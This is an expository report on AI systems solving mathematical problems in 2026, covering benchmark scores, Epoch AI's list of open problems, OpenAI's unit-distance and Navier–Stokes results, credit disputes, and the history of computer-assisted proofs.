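In October 2026 the organisers ran the test again, with human proofs of up to 12 pages and five new entries. This time a wrong answer could lose marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half.

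ProofCouncil, now running mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, another harness called MerLean solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Siege submitted nothing for five problems, which was better than guessing under the new rule. Humanize, built on the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K3, solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, both less than in June.

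With only ten problems, the score of a system that has a 60% chance of solving each one will typically vary by about one and a half problems from one set to the next, so OpenAI's rise from five to seven could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation given ProofCouncil's rise, the fall in cost and the longer proofs. The writing improved less. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative marks for exposition.

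### Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems

Only a few people know the answers to First Proof's questions. Since early 2026 Epoch AI has also kept a list of questions that were unanswered when added, graded as "moderately interesting", "solid result", "major advance" or "breakthrough". For each problem it wrote a program, called a verifier, that can check a proposed solution without a known one to compare it with.

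A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Until 2026 nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to search, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. In August, according to the change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for open problems, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

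The same week, Epoch AI marked another problem as solved by humans. The question was whether M₂₃, a group with about ten million symmetries, is the Galois group of some polynomial equation, meaning the group of symmetries among its solutions. The team had used AI heavily, and one author said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the machine reasoning. After several cases like this, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label in September.

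Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved on the list was in the lowest grade, and that several models could solve it. The list has needed other repairs. Epoch AI later dropped a problem about hypergraphs because it wasn't notable enough. It dropped two others because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions, and another because it was no longer sure that a small enough counterexample existed. Importance is also a matter of taste. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who helped choose the problems, wrote for Epoch AI that every mathematician would look at some of them and think "why on earth did they include that?"

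AI had not solved any problem in the top two grades by August 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In late November the list still had 50 problems. The log's latest entry, from 16 September, doesn't include the grades of the solved problems, so it is unclear whether AI has since solved any in the top two. Even if it hasn't, that wouldn't put an upper limit on what AI can do, because the list can include only problems whose solutions a special-purpose program can check. This excludes the Riemann hypothesis, for example, because checking individual cases could not prove it.

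### What the tests leave out

All these tests give the machine its question. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of First Proof's founders, told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, which is answerable but probably not interesting. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and write that they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, Thurston had to find a new way to think about geometric shapes, and Richard Hamilton had to invent equations for how they change. A test that gave a machine Perelman's question and everything published by then would not measure its ability to make either contribution.

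Anyone attempting a set question also knows that somebody can answer it. First Proof partly hides the answer by asking "is this true?", which can make a question harder. One author and his collaborators spent two or three hours trying to prove a statement about a geometric space before they found a counterexample. But a solver still knows that a specialist has settled the question in a few pages, and can drop any approach that looks longer. A mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true, or whether anyone could prove it with existing methods.

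The limit on length matters because errors accumulate. If each page of a proof had a 2% chance of containing a fatal mistake, an 8-page proof would have an 85% chance of being sound and a 100-page proof only 13%. A good score on short lemmas is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do on long papers. Machine checking reduces this problem because an agent can find and repair a bad step before continuing, but none of First Proof's rounds required entrants to submit formal proofs.

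### Scores and open problems

AI scores on mathematics tests usually climb steeply to the top. Epoch AI notes that school mathematics was still a challenge in mid-2024, and FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated a little over two years later. On open problems, the success rate has mostly been below 10%. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) without human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then selected 68 of the 652 problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty, and gave five models $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but went over the budget.

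OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems was much larger, but the company had tried about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of those it tried. Even counting partial solutions, the rate was about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The company has not said which problems its model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). One remedy, used in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), is to draw conjectures at random and count the failures as well.

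GPT-6 Astra thus scored 97.6%, 70% and 3% on three tests within about six weeks. Some of the gap must come from the difference between questions with known answers and questions without them. But the set of open problems also keeps getting harder, because once a machine solves an Erdős problem, the next test leaves it out. A model could improve for years and still score 3% on the remaining problems, so the number and importance of the problems solved are better measures of progress than the percentage.

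AI models solved open problems before public models could solve every problem in these tests. OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, a few weeks before the best public systems failed to prove three of First Proof's ten lemmas. Its Navier–Stokes solution came in September, a month before GPT-6 Astra, working alone, failed to prove three more. First Proof's rules explain much of this, because it tests models that anyone can buy, and both discoveries came from unreleased ones. The organisers also spent $36 running GPT-6 Astra on ten lemmas, while OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents on a single problem.

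## The open problems machines have solved

In May 2026, a language model answered a geometry question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, in a single run. Human contributions to this and later results that year ranged from typing a prompt to working with the models for months.

### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance in the same grid. The points at distance √1105 from (0, 0) include (4, 33), (9, 32), (12, 31) and (23, 24), which make 32 points with their mirror images. Shrinking the grid until √1105 becomes 1 gives nearly every point of a large grid 32 others at distance one, which makes about 16n pairs.

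Larger grids contain distances that occur in still more directions, but the gain is slow. The number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon improved the result by showing that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 reaches 10 only when n is about 10⁷¹, but any fixed δ above zero makes the conjecture false.

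The proof builds on the reason √1105 works so well. The grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, each prime factor of 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 splits into two mirror-image factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying the three together gives eight possible numbers of the same size, and quarter turns of these give all 32 points.

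OpenAI's model replaced this system with larger ones, algebraic number fields, in which a prime can split into many more factors. The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in a high-dimensional space, and keeping one coordinate of each grid point places them all in the plane. The model used a slightly finer grid that contains many numbers of size exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these to a grid point gives another grid point exactly one unit away in the plane. As the field gets larger, the number of points and the number of these size-1 numbers both grow exponentially, so the second is a fixed power of the first, which gives the fixed δ.

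In most families of fields the grid also becomes sparser as the field grows, which would cancel the gain. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of fields that avoid this problem. Number theorists knew these towers well but had not connected them to distances in the plane.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". According to Sawin, the people involved at OpenAI were Lijie Chen, who used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who checked the proof. People then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *Remarks*, nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof. The model had used many different primes and had to balance their number against the sparseness of the grid. Sawin saw that using one prime many times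 is enough.

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, said that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to finish. Each of these was unlikely, and few people would have met all four conditions.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise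 Erdős's grid, and use number fields of increasing size. He guessed that a related theorem of Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need a much longer list. But he wrote that he would have recommended the paper to *Annals* without hesitation, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away.

### Blow-up with a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, internal friction (viscosity) and outside forces. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

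The Clay Mathematics Institute would accept a proof of any one of four statements about fluid flow as a solution to its Navier–Stokes problem. A and B are the claims that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). C and D are the claims that some flow in the same two settings breaks down, with a smooth outside force allowed. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents proved C and D. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force stirs it, and after a finite time the speed becomes infinite at some point.

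The force has to be smooth because the problem would otherwise be trivial. We could write down any flow that blows up, put it into the equations, and define the force as whatever is left over. That force would normally become infinite along with the flow. In OpenAI's solution, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread. Acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous near the centre, but they cancel so precisely that the leftover force stays smooth. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. If the speed rises tenfold while the volume of the region falls a thousandfold, the energy in it falls to a tenth, since energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed.

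Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a method for constructing forced blow-ups, which Tao explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026). The method starts with a smooth flow and the force that drives it, then adds a much finer ripple. If the ripple is chosen well, the existing flow amplifies it exponentially, so it becomes large just before the blow-up time while needing almost no extra force. The sum then becomes the new starting flow, and the process repeats infinitely many times with ever finer ripples.

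The force must shrink very quickly in this process. A force ripple of height a that is k times finer has slopes of about a × k, slopes of slopes of about a × k², and so on. For the total force to be smooth, all of these must stay bounded, so the heights must fall faster than any power of k rises. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had mostly managed only rough forces. In August, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, constructed smooth ones for two simpler equations with a lot of help from language models. One was the Euler equations, which are Navier–Stokes without viscosity. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that their method was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

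### Ten thousand agents and their managers

On 1 September, after its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI told some groups to prove statements A and B and others to prove C and D.

Staff also gave the system some "easier" problems. For one of these, nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the rest, and partway through they switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model. The group that solved the problem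 had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for about a century in total. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI spent on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though OpenAI used a different model and does not pay its own list price.

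People did more than state the problem. They chose a stepping stone, noticed that it had worked, and decided which results each group should see, much as a research supervisor does. But no one at OpenAI has described giving the agents a mathematical idea.

### Who deserves the credit

Buckmaster gave a different account of how OpenAI came to use a force. As Scientific American reports it, OpenAI already had a team on Navier–Stokes, heard rumours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, and then concentrated on forcing, a part of the Clay problem that mathematicians had often ignored. Buckmaster found this suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. He and Alpöge had also been using OpenAI's tools on their drafts. Buckmaster said he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI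 had used their data.

OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, but says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations. In September it wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

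The public evidence doesn't settle whether the model learned anything from the drafts. It is easier to explain why OpenAI's agents tried a force. Statements C and D are in the official problem, so a company that covered every variant would have covered them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were also already public, and the agents could read a copy of the internet. Scientific American credits the two mathematicians with originally developing the approach the AI used. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University likewise said the AI had followed mathematicians who had been building this programme for many years.

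The rumour alone may also have helped OpenAI. By Gowers's measure, knowing that a problem has just become solvable is a valuable hint, because it gives a searcher reason to keep going. Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably not have put 10,000 agents on one problem that week.

More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement about the announcement, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). They complained that OpenAI had rushed, leaving no time to write the proof up properly or cite other people's work. The rush also led Buckmaster and Alpöge to release their papers earlier than they had planned, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the writing.

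### Blow-up without a force

OpenAI's solution left statement A undecided, because a flow that breaks down under a force might still stay smooth without one. Alpöge and Buckmaster settled the question on 20 November by proving that unforced Navier–Stokes can also blow up. The same day, they and Matei Coiculescu published a proof of blow-up for the unforced Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both proofs have Lean versions and that the authors relied heavily on AI.

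The Navier–Stokes proof uses a flow that repeats its own pattern on ever smaller scales. If some flow solves the equations, so does a copy that is half the size, moves twice as fast, and takes a quarter of the time. Suppose a flow turned into such a copy of itself after one second. The copy would do the same a quarter of a second later, and the next copy a sixteenth of a second after that. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, the speed would double infinitely many times in 4/3 seconds. The energy in the shrinking core would halve at each stage, because the square of the speed quadruples while the volume shrinks to an eighth.

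Nobody can write down a formula for such a flow, so the authors computed an approximate one and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. The square root of 2 is a simpler example of this reasoning. The square of 1.414 is slightly below 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly above it, so an exact root must lie between them, even though a computer never calculates it exactly. For a fluid, the unknown is a whole flow rather than a number, and the errors are far harder to control. Tao notes that experts had expected this approach to work.

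Tao called the Euler paper human-readable. The Navier–Stokes paper is readable only "technically", and he thought it still needed a professional write-up. OpenAI's agents had already settled the unforced Euler question in September, so two groups using AI reached the same answer within about eleven weeks of each other.

### Waves, signals and networks

Ripples that travel inward from a ring on a pond meet at the centre in a brief, tall spike. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how much this focusing matters when we average a wave's height over a stretch of time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) contains a proof of the conjecture. The company's models found the proof on 18 October and formalised it in Lean the next day.

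The result also settles questions that seem unrelated to time. A high-frequency wave can travel as a narrow beam. If we could pack beams pointing in every direction into a very small space, they would overlap for too long, and the average would exceed the limit in the local smoothing conjecture. So we can't pack them that tightly, which is roughly the Kakeya conjecture. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and on 6 October OpenAI had released a solution in four dimensions. The local smoothing theorem covers every dimension. It is also the less comforting answer to Gowers's worry, because it is a proof about all waves and a lucky example could not have settled it.

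The Fourier transform turns n measurements of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies. Each strength is a weighted sum of all the measurements, so the obvious method takes about n² steps. Since 1965 engineers have used the fast Fourier transform, which splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results. Repeated halving brings the total down to about n log n. For a million measurements that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

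On 24 November OpenAI proved that the smallest possible number of steps is about n times the square root of log n, or between 4 and 5 million in the same example, ignoring constant factors. The result includes a method that achieves this and a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that the result applies to linear circuits, in which each step may only multiply earlier values by fixed numbers and add them. The proof has a Lean version.

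Another paper that OpenAI released that day is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by Volker Strassen's. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, OpenAI had shown in October that the work for n-by-n grids can grow about as slowly as n^2.25. The November paper argues that it can't grow more slowly. The exponent must be at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of proving a higher minimum. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the right exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's paper.

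The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used a model in a more ordinary way to solve an open problem about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The lowest-weight link leading out of any group of points belongs in this set, so a program can build the set link by link. The hard part is finding those links without first sorting all the weights. A method from 1995 does this in time proportional to the number of links, but it makes random choices. The best proven time limit for a method without randomness was longer by a factor that is at most about 4 for any network that could physically exist. The three removed that factor on 23 November.

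Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes the three authors as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention" and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. Aaronson thinks this way of working has become standard. The gain in speed is only of theoretical interest, but the question had been open for decades.

### Four thousand attempts

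Each of these results is what Epoch AI calls an "existence proof", which shows that a machine can do something but not how often. The $2,000 cost given in OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, covers only the tokens "needed to find solutions", not failed attempts. The wording suggests a total for all ten problems, although Willison took it as the price of each. OpenAI had also said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

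The closest thing to a full record is OpenAI's release of 6 October. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 "result families". A family can include a main result, its consequences, and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was open. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The exceptions included one of the most striking results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip, which is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

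The success rate is 9.3% if partial progress counts, and errors probably change this figure very little. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised another 14 manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so around 216 did not. If one in ten of those were wrong, the rate would fall to 8.8%.

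How OpenAI chose the problems and results matters more. The company published only results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems that weren't counted, which would make 9.3% too low. But several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, it could have chosen questions it was likely to answer, and the rate would be too high as a guide to how it does on problems mathematicians care about. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant.

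The rate also depends on effort. OpenAI said that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If the failures took as long, the company used about 32 hours of computing for each success, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort used. Some of the roughly 3,600 failed attempts might have succeeded with more agents or a second prompt. The 9.3% is therefore the success rate of one model, using one procedure that took little computing, on a list that OpenAI chose.

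Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, because that is how open science works. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind their results. OpenAI gave averages and the number of attempts, but not the model's name, the computing used on each problem, or the full set of prompts.

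A few failures are public. OpenAI's agents attempted every open Millennium problem in September, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* notes that the October release solved none of the five other than Navier–Stokes. Those attempts were short because OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. Alpöge and an Anthropic model proved one of the five, the Riemann hypothesis, six weeks after the release.

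### From unaided to human-led

The table starts with results that machines reached almost unaided, with no human ideas after the problem was stated, and ends with results that people led. The order relies on accounts from the people involved.

| Result | What people did | Time and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance counterexample, May | Ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems, checked the proof, improved the writing | One attempt |
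| Most of the 372 result families, October | Gave one prompt per problem and chose what to publish | One agent, about three hours of computing per result |
| Fourier transform bound, November | OpenAI credits an internal model | Not given |
| Minimum spanning trees, November | Verified, simplified and clarified the model's ideas | Not given |
| Unforced Euler, OpenAI, September | Chose it as a stepping stone | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours |
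| Forced Navier–Stokes, September | Chose the stepping stone, moved agents between problems, passed ideas between groups | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | A mathematician combined two ideas and set the direction | Not given |
| Unforced Euler and Navier–Stokes, Buckmaster and Alpöge, November | Worked with the models throughout and wrote a readable Euler proof | Not given |
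| Better unit distance exponent, May | Sawin reworked the model's construction | No agents reported |

The local smoothing proof probably belongs near the top because OpenAI credits its models with it, but we can't tell from that credit alone how the models were prompted.

The hardest problems are not at the top of the table. People stayed involved in all three results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, but the machines may not have needed them. OpenAI's staff intervened partly to save time and stopped once they had a solution, so nobody knows what the agents would have done alone in another month.

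The definition of "unaided" also doesn't count help that came before the question. The unit distance proof depends on towers of number fields from the 1960s, and the Navier–Stokes proof on a research programme that was still under way. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, whose team studied the Euler equations using a neural network with the laws of physics built in, told the Straits Times that OpenAI's system was in some sense more reliant on humans than hers. But somebody had to design her network for the task. Human mathematicians rely on earlier papers too, so it would be odd to hold this against a machine unless the decisive idea is recent and comes from someone still working on it.

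Sutherland thinks people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until they can run the model themselves. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another team's similar attempt on the unit distance problem, using a system that organises many agents. The team ran it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof, which suggests that the discovery did not depend on one company's secret model. But the developers knew the conjecture was false when they chose the problem, whereas nobody had known that in May.

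## Proofs too long for anyone to read

Nobody has read Alpöge and Claude's original proof of the Riemann hypothesis in full, and probably nobody ever will. Mathematicians first had to decide how to treat a proof too long to read fifty years earlier, after Appel and Haken used a computer to show that four colours are enough for any map.

### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kempe's 1879 proof was wrong, but its plan was sound. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, we could shrink that country to nothing, colour the remaining map with four colours (which must be possible, because it has fewer countries), and then restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use.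 So a smallest map that needs five colours has no country with three neighbours. Kempe hoped to rule out enough features this way that every map would have at least one of them.

Appel and Haken made the plan work with a list of nearly 2,000 patterns, each a cluster of adjoining countries. They showed that a smallest bad map would have to contain at least one of these patterns but couldn't contain any of them, so there are no bad maps.

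People showed, mostly by hand, that the patterns are unavoidable. Each country gets a score of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, the scores on a globe add up to 12. A cube, for example, has six faces with four neighbours each, so its scores add up to 6 × 2 = 12. Appel and Haken wrote nearly 500 rules for passing scores between nearby countries. The total stays at 12, so some country must end up with a positive score, and they checked that one of the listed patterns always lies close to it. The checking filled about 400 pages of microfiche.

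A computer did the rest, which nobody could repeat by hand. Up to 14 countries can surround a pattern, and there are 199,291 essentially different ways to colour a ring of 14. For each one, the program had to check, roughly speaking, that the colouring extends across the pattern, or would after some colours outside the pattern were swapped.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof. Accepting the computer proof of the four color theorem meant trusting that a machine had worked properly, which is closer to the evidence physicists use. Tymoczko imagined a colony of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. After proving many theorems in the usual way, Simon starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the colony comes to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought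 that appealing to a computer was no better. Paul Teller replied a year later that surveying is how people check a proof and isn't part of what makes it one. That seems right, but the Martians still have no other way to check Simon's work.

The longest-lasting doubts were about the part of the proof done by hand. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt worked through about 40% of the unavoidability argument and found a mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the whole proof and gave up. As far as they knew, nobody had ever fully verified the part done by hand. They wrote their own proof instead, which followed the same plan but used 633 patterns and 32 rules, and a computer could check both halves. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in Coq, a proof checker older than Lean.

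### The Kepler conjecture

Greengrocers stack oranges so that they fill about 74% of the space. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more. This is hard to prove because infinitely many balls can be arranged in infinitely many ways. Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, showed that any denser packing would have to contain a cluster of balls with an unusually high score on a certain formula. They reduced the possible clusters to about 5,000 types. A computer then calculated an upper limit on the score for each type, solving around 100,000 optimisation problems in total.

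Hales announced the proof in 1998, with roughly 300 pages of argument and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. After several years, the twelve referees for *Annals* reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but couldn't check all the calculations and had run out of energy. The journal's unusual disclaimer reflects the fact that referees don't normally attach a percentage to a theorem.

Hales started the formalization project in 2003 and thought it might take 20 years. The team finished in August 2014, after 11 years. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team confirmed the theorem, as the referees had believed, but also found errors in the written proof that justified the referees' unease, including a gap that had to be repaired.

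### Two hundred terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as in 3² + 4² = 5². In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether it is possible to paint every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that it is impossible. The numbers up to 7,824 can be painted this way, but adding 7,825 creates seven new triples, and every colouring then fails.

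There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to paint the numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits, but a program doesn't have to check them all because painting some numbers forces the colors of others. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, which restricts the other triples containing 5. The three researchers wrote rules for deciding which numbers to paint first, so that each choice forced as many others as possible. They used these rules to split the problem into about a million smaller ones, which 800 processors finished in two days. For each, the program recorded the chain of forced choices that ended in a contradiction.

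The full record takes up 200 terabytes. At 3,000 characters a page it would fill about 67 billion pages, and a person reading ten pages a day would need 18 million years. Yet few people doubted the result for long, because every step is the same trivial kind and a simple program can check all the steps. By 2017 another team had confirmed it with a formally verified checker. The record contains no explanation of why the limit is 7,825.

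### A short proof that was hard to follow

The Robbins problem shows that a machine proof can be hard to understand without being long. In the algebra of logic, x + y stands for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". Around 1933 Herbert Robbins proposed that all the laws of this algebra follow from three. Two are that order and bracketing don't matter in a sum, and the third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x. The three laws are easy to check, but for sixty years nobody could prove that the rest follow from them.

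In the 1980s Steve Winker showed that to prove the Robbins conjecture, it would be enough to prove that two elements, C and D, exist with C + D = C. In 1996 McCune's program EQP derived this from Robbins's laws after about eight days of searching. The final proof had fewer than 20 steps, each a substitution of one equation into another. A patient reader could check them all in an afternoon, and another program confirmed them, so mathematicians accepted the proof within weeks.

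But the equations contain long nests of brackets, with no indication of why anyone would write them down. Mathematicians including Louis Kauffman and Bernd Dahn then worked out versions that a person could follow. Kauffman redrew the algebra with boxes in place of the letter n to make its patterns visible.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which Euler rewrote as a product with one factor for each prime. Riemann extended the function to complex values of s. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and he suspected that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

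The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how far the number of primes up to N can differ from the standard estimate, which refines the formula in the prime number theorem. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is less than √N × ln N ÷ 8π for every N from 2,657 upwards. For a million, that bound is about 550. A proof of the hypothesis would make Schoenfeld's result, and a great many others like it, unconditional.

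*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved that statement, so they could not have made the problem easier by rewording it. They also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in a regular sequence, such as the numbers ending in 7, as the zeta function describes all primes. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't cover the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same pattern.

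Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some number fields. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, that proof assumes three outside results, and someone still has to confirm that the formal versions match the published theorems.

### The strategy

In the 1940s, André Weil used algebraic geometry to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov later found an argument that needs only elementary properties of polynomials, and Lichtman (2020) told an Oxford seminar that others had since shortened it to a "5 page gem".

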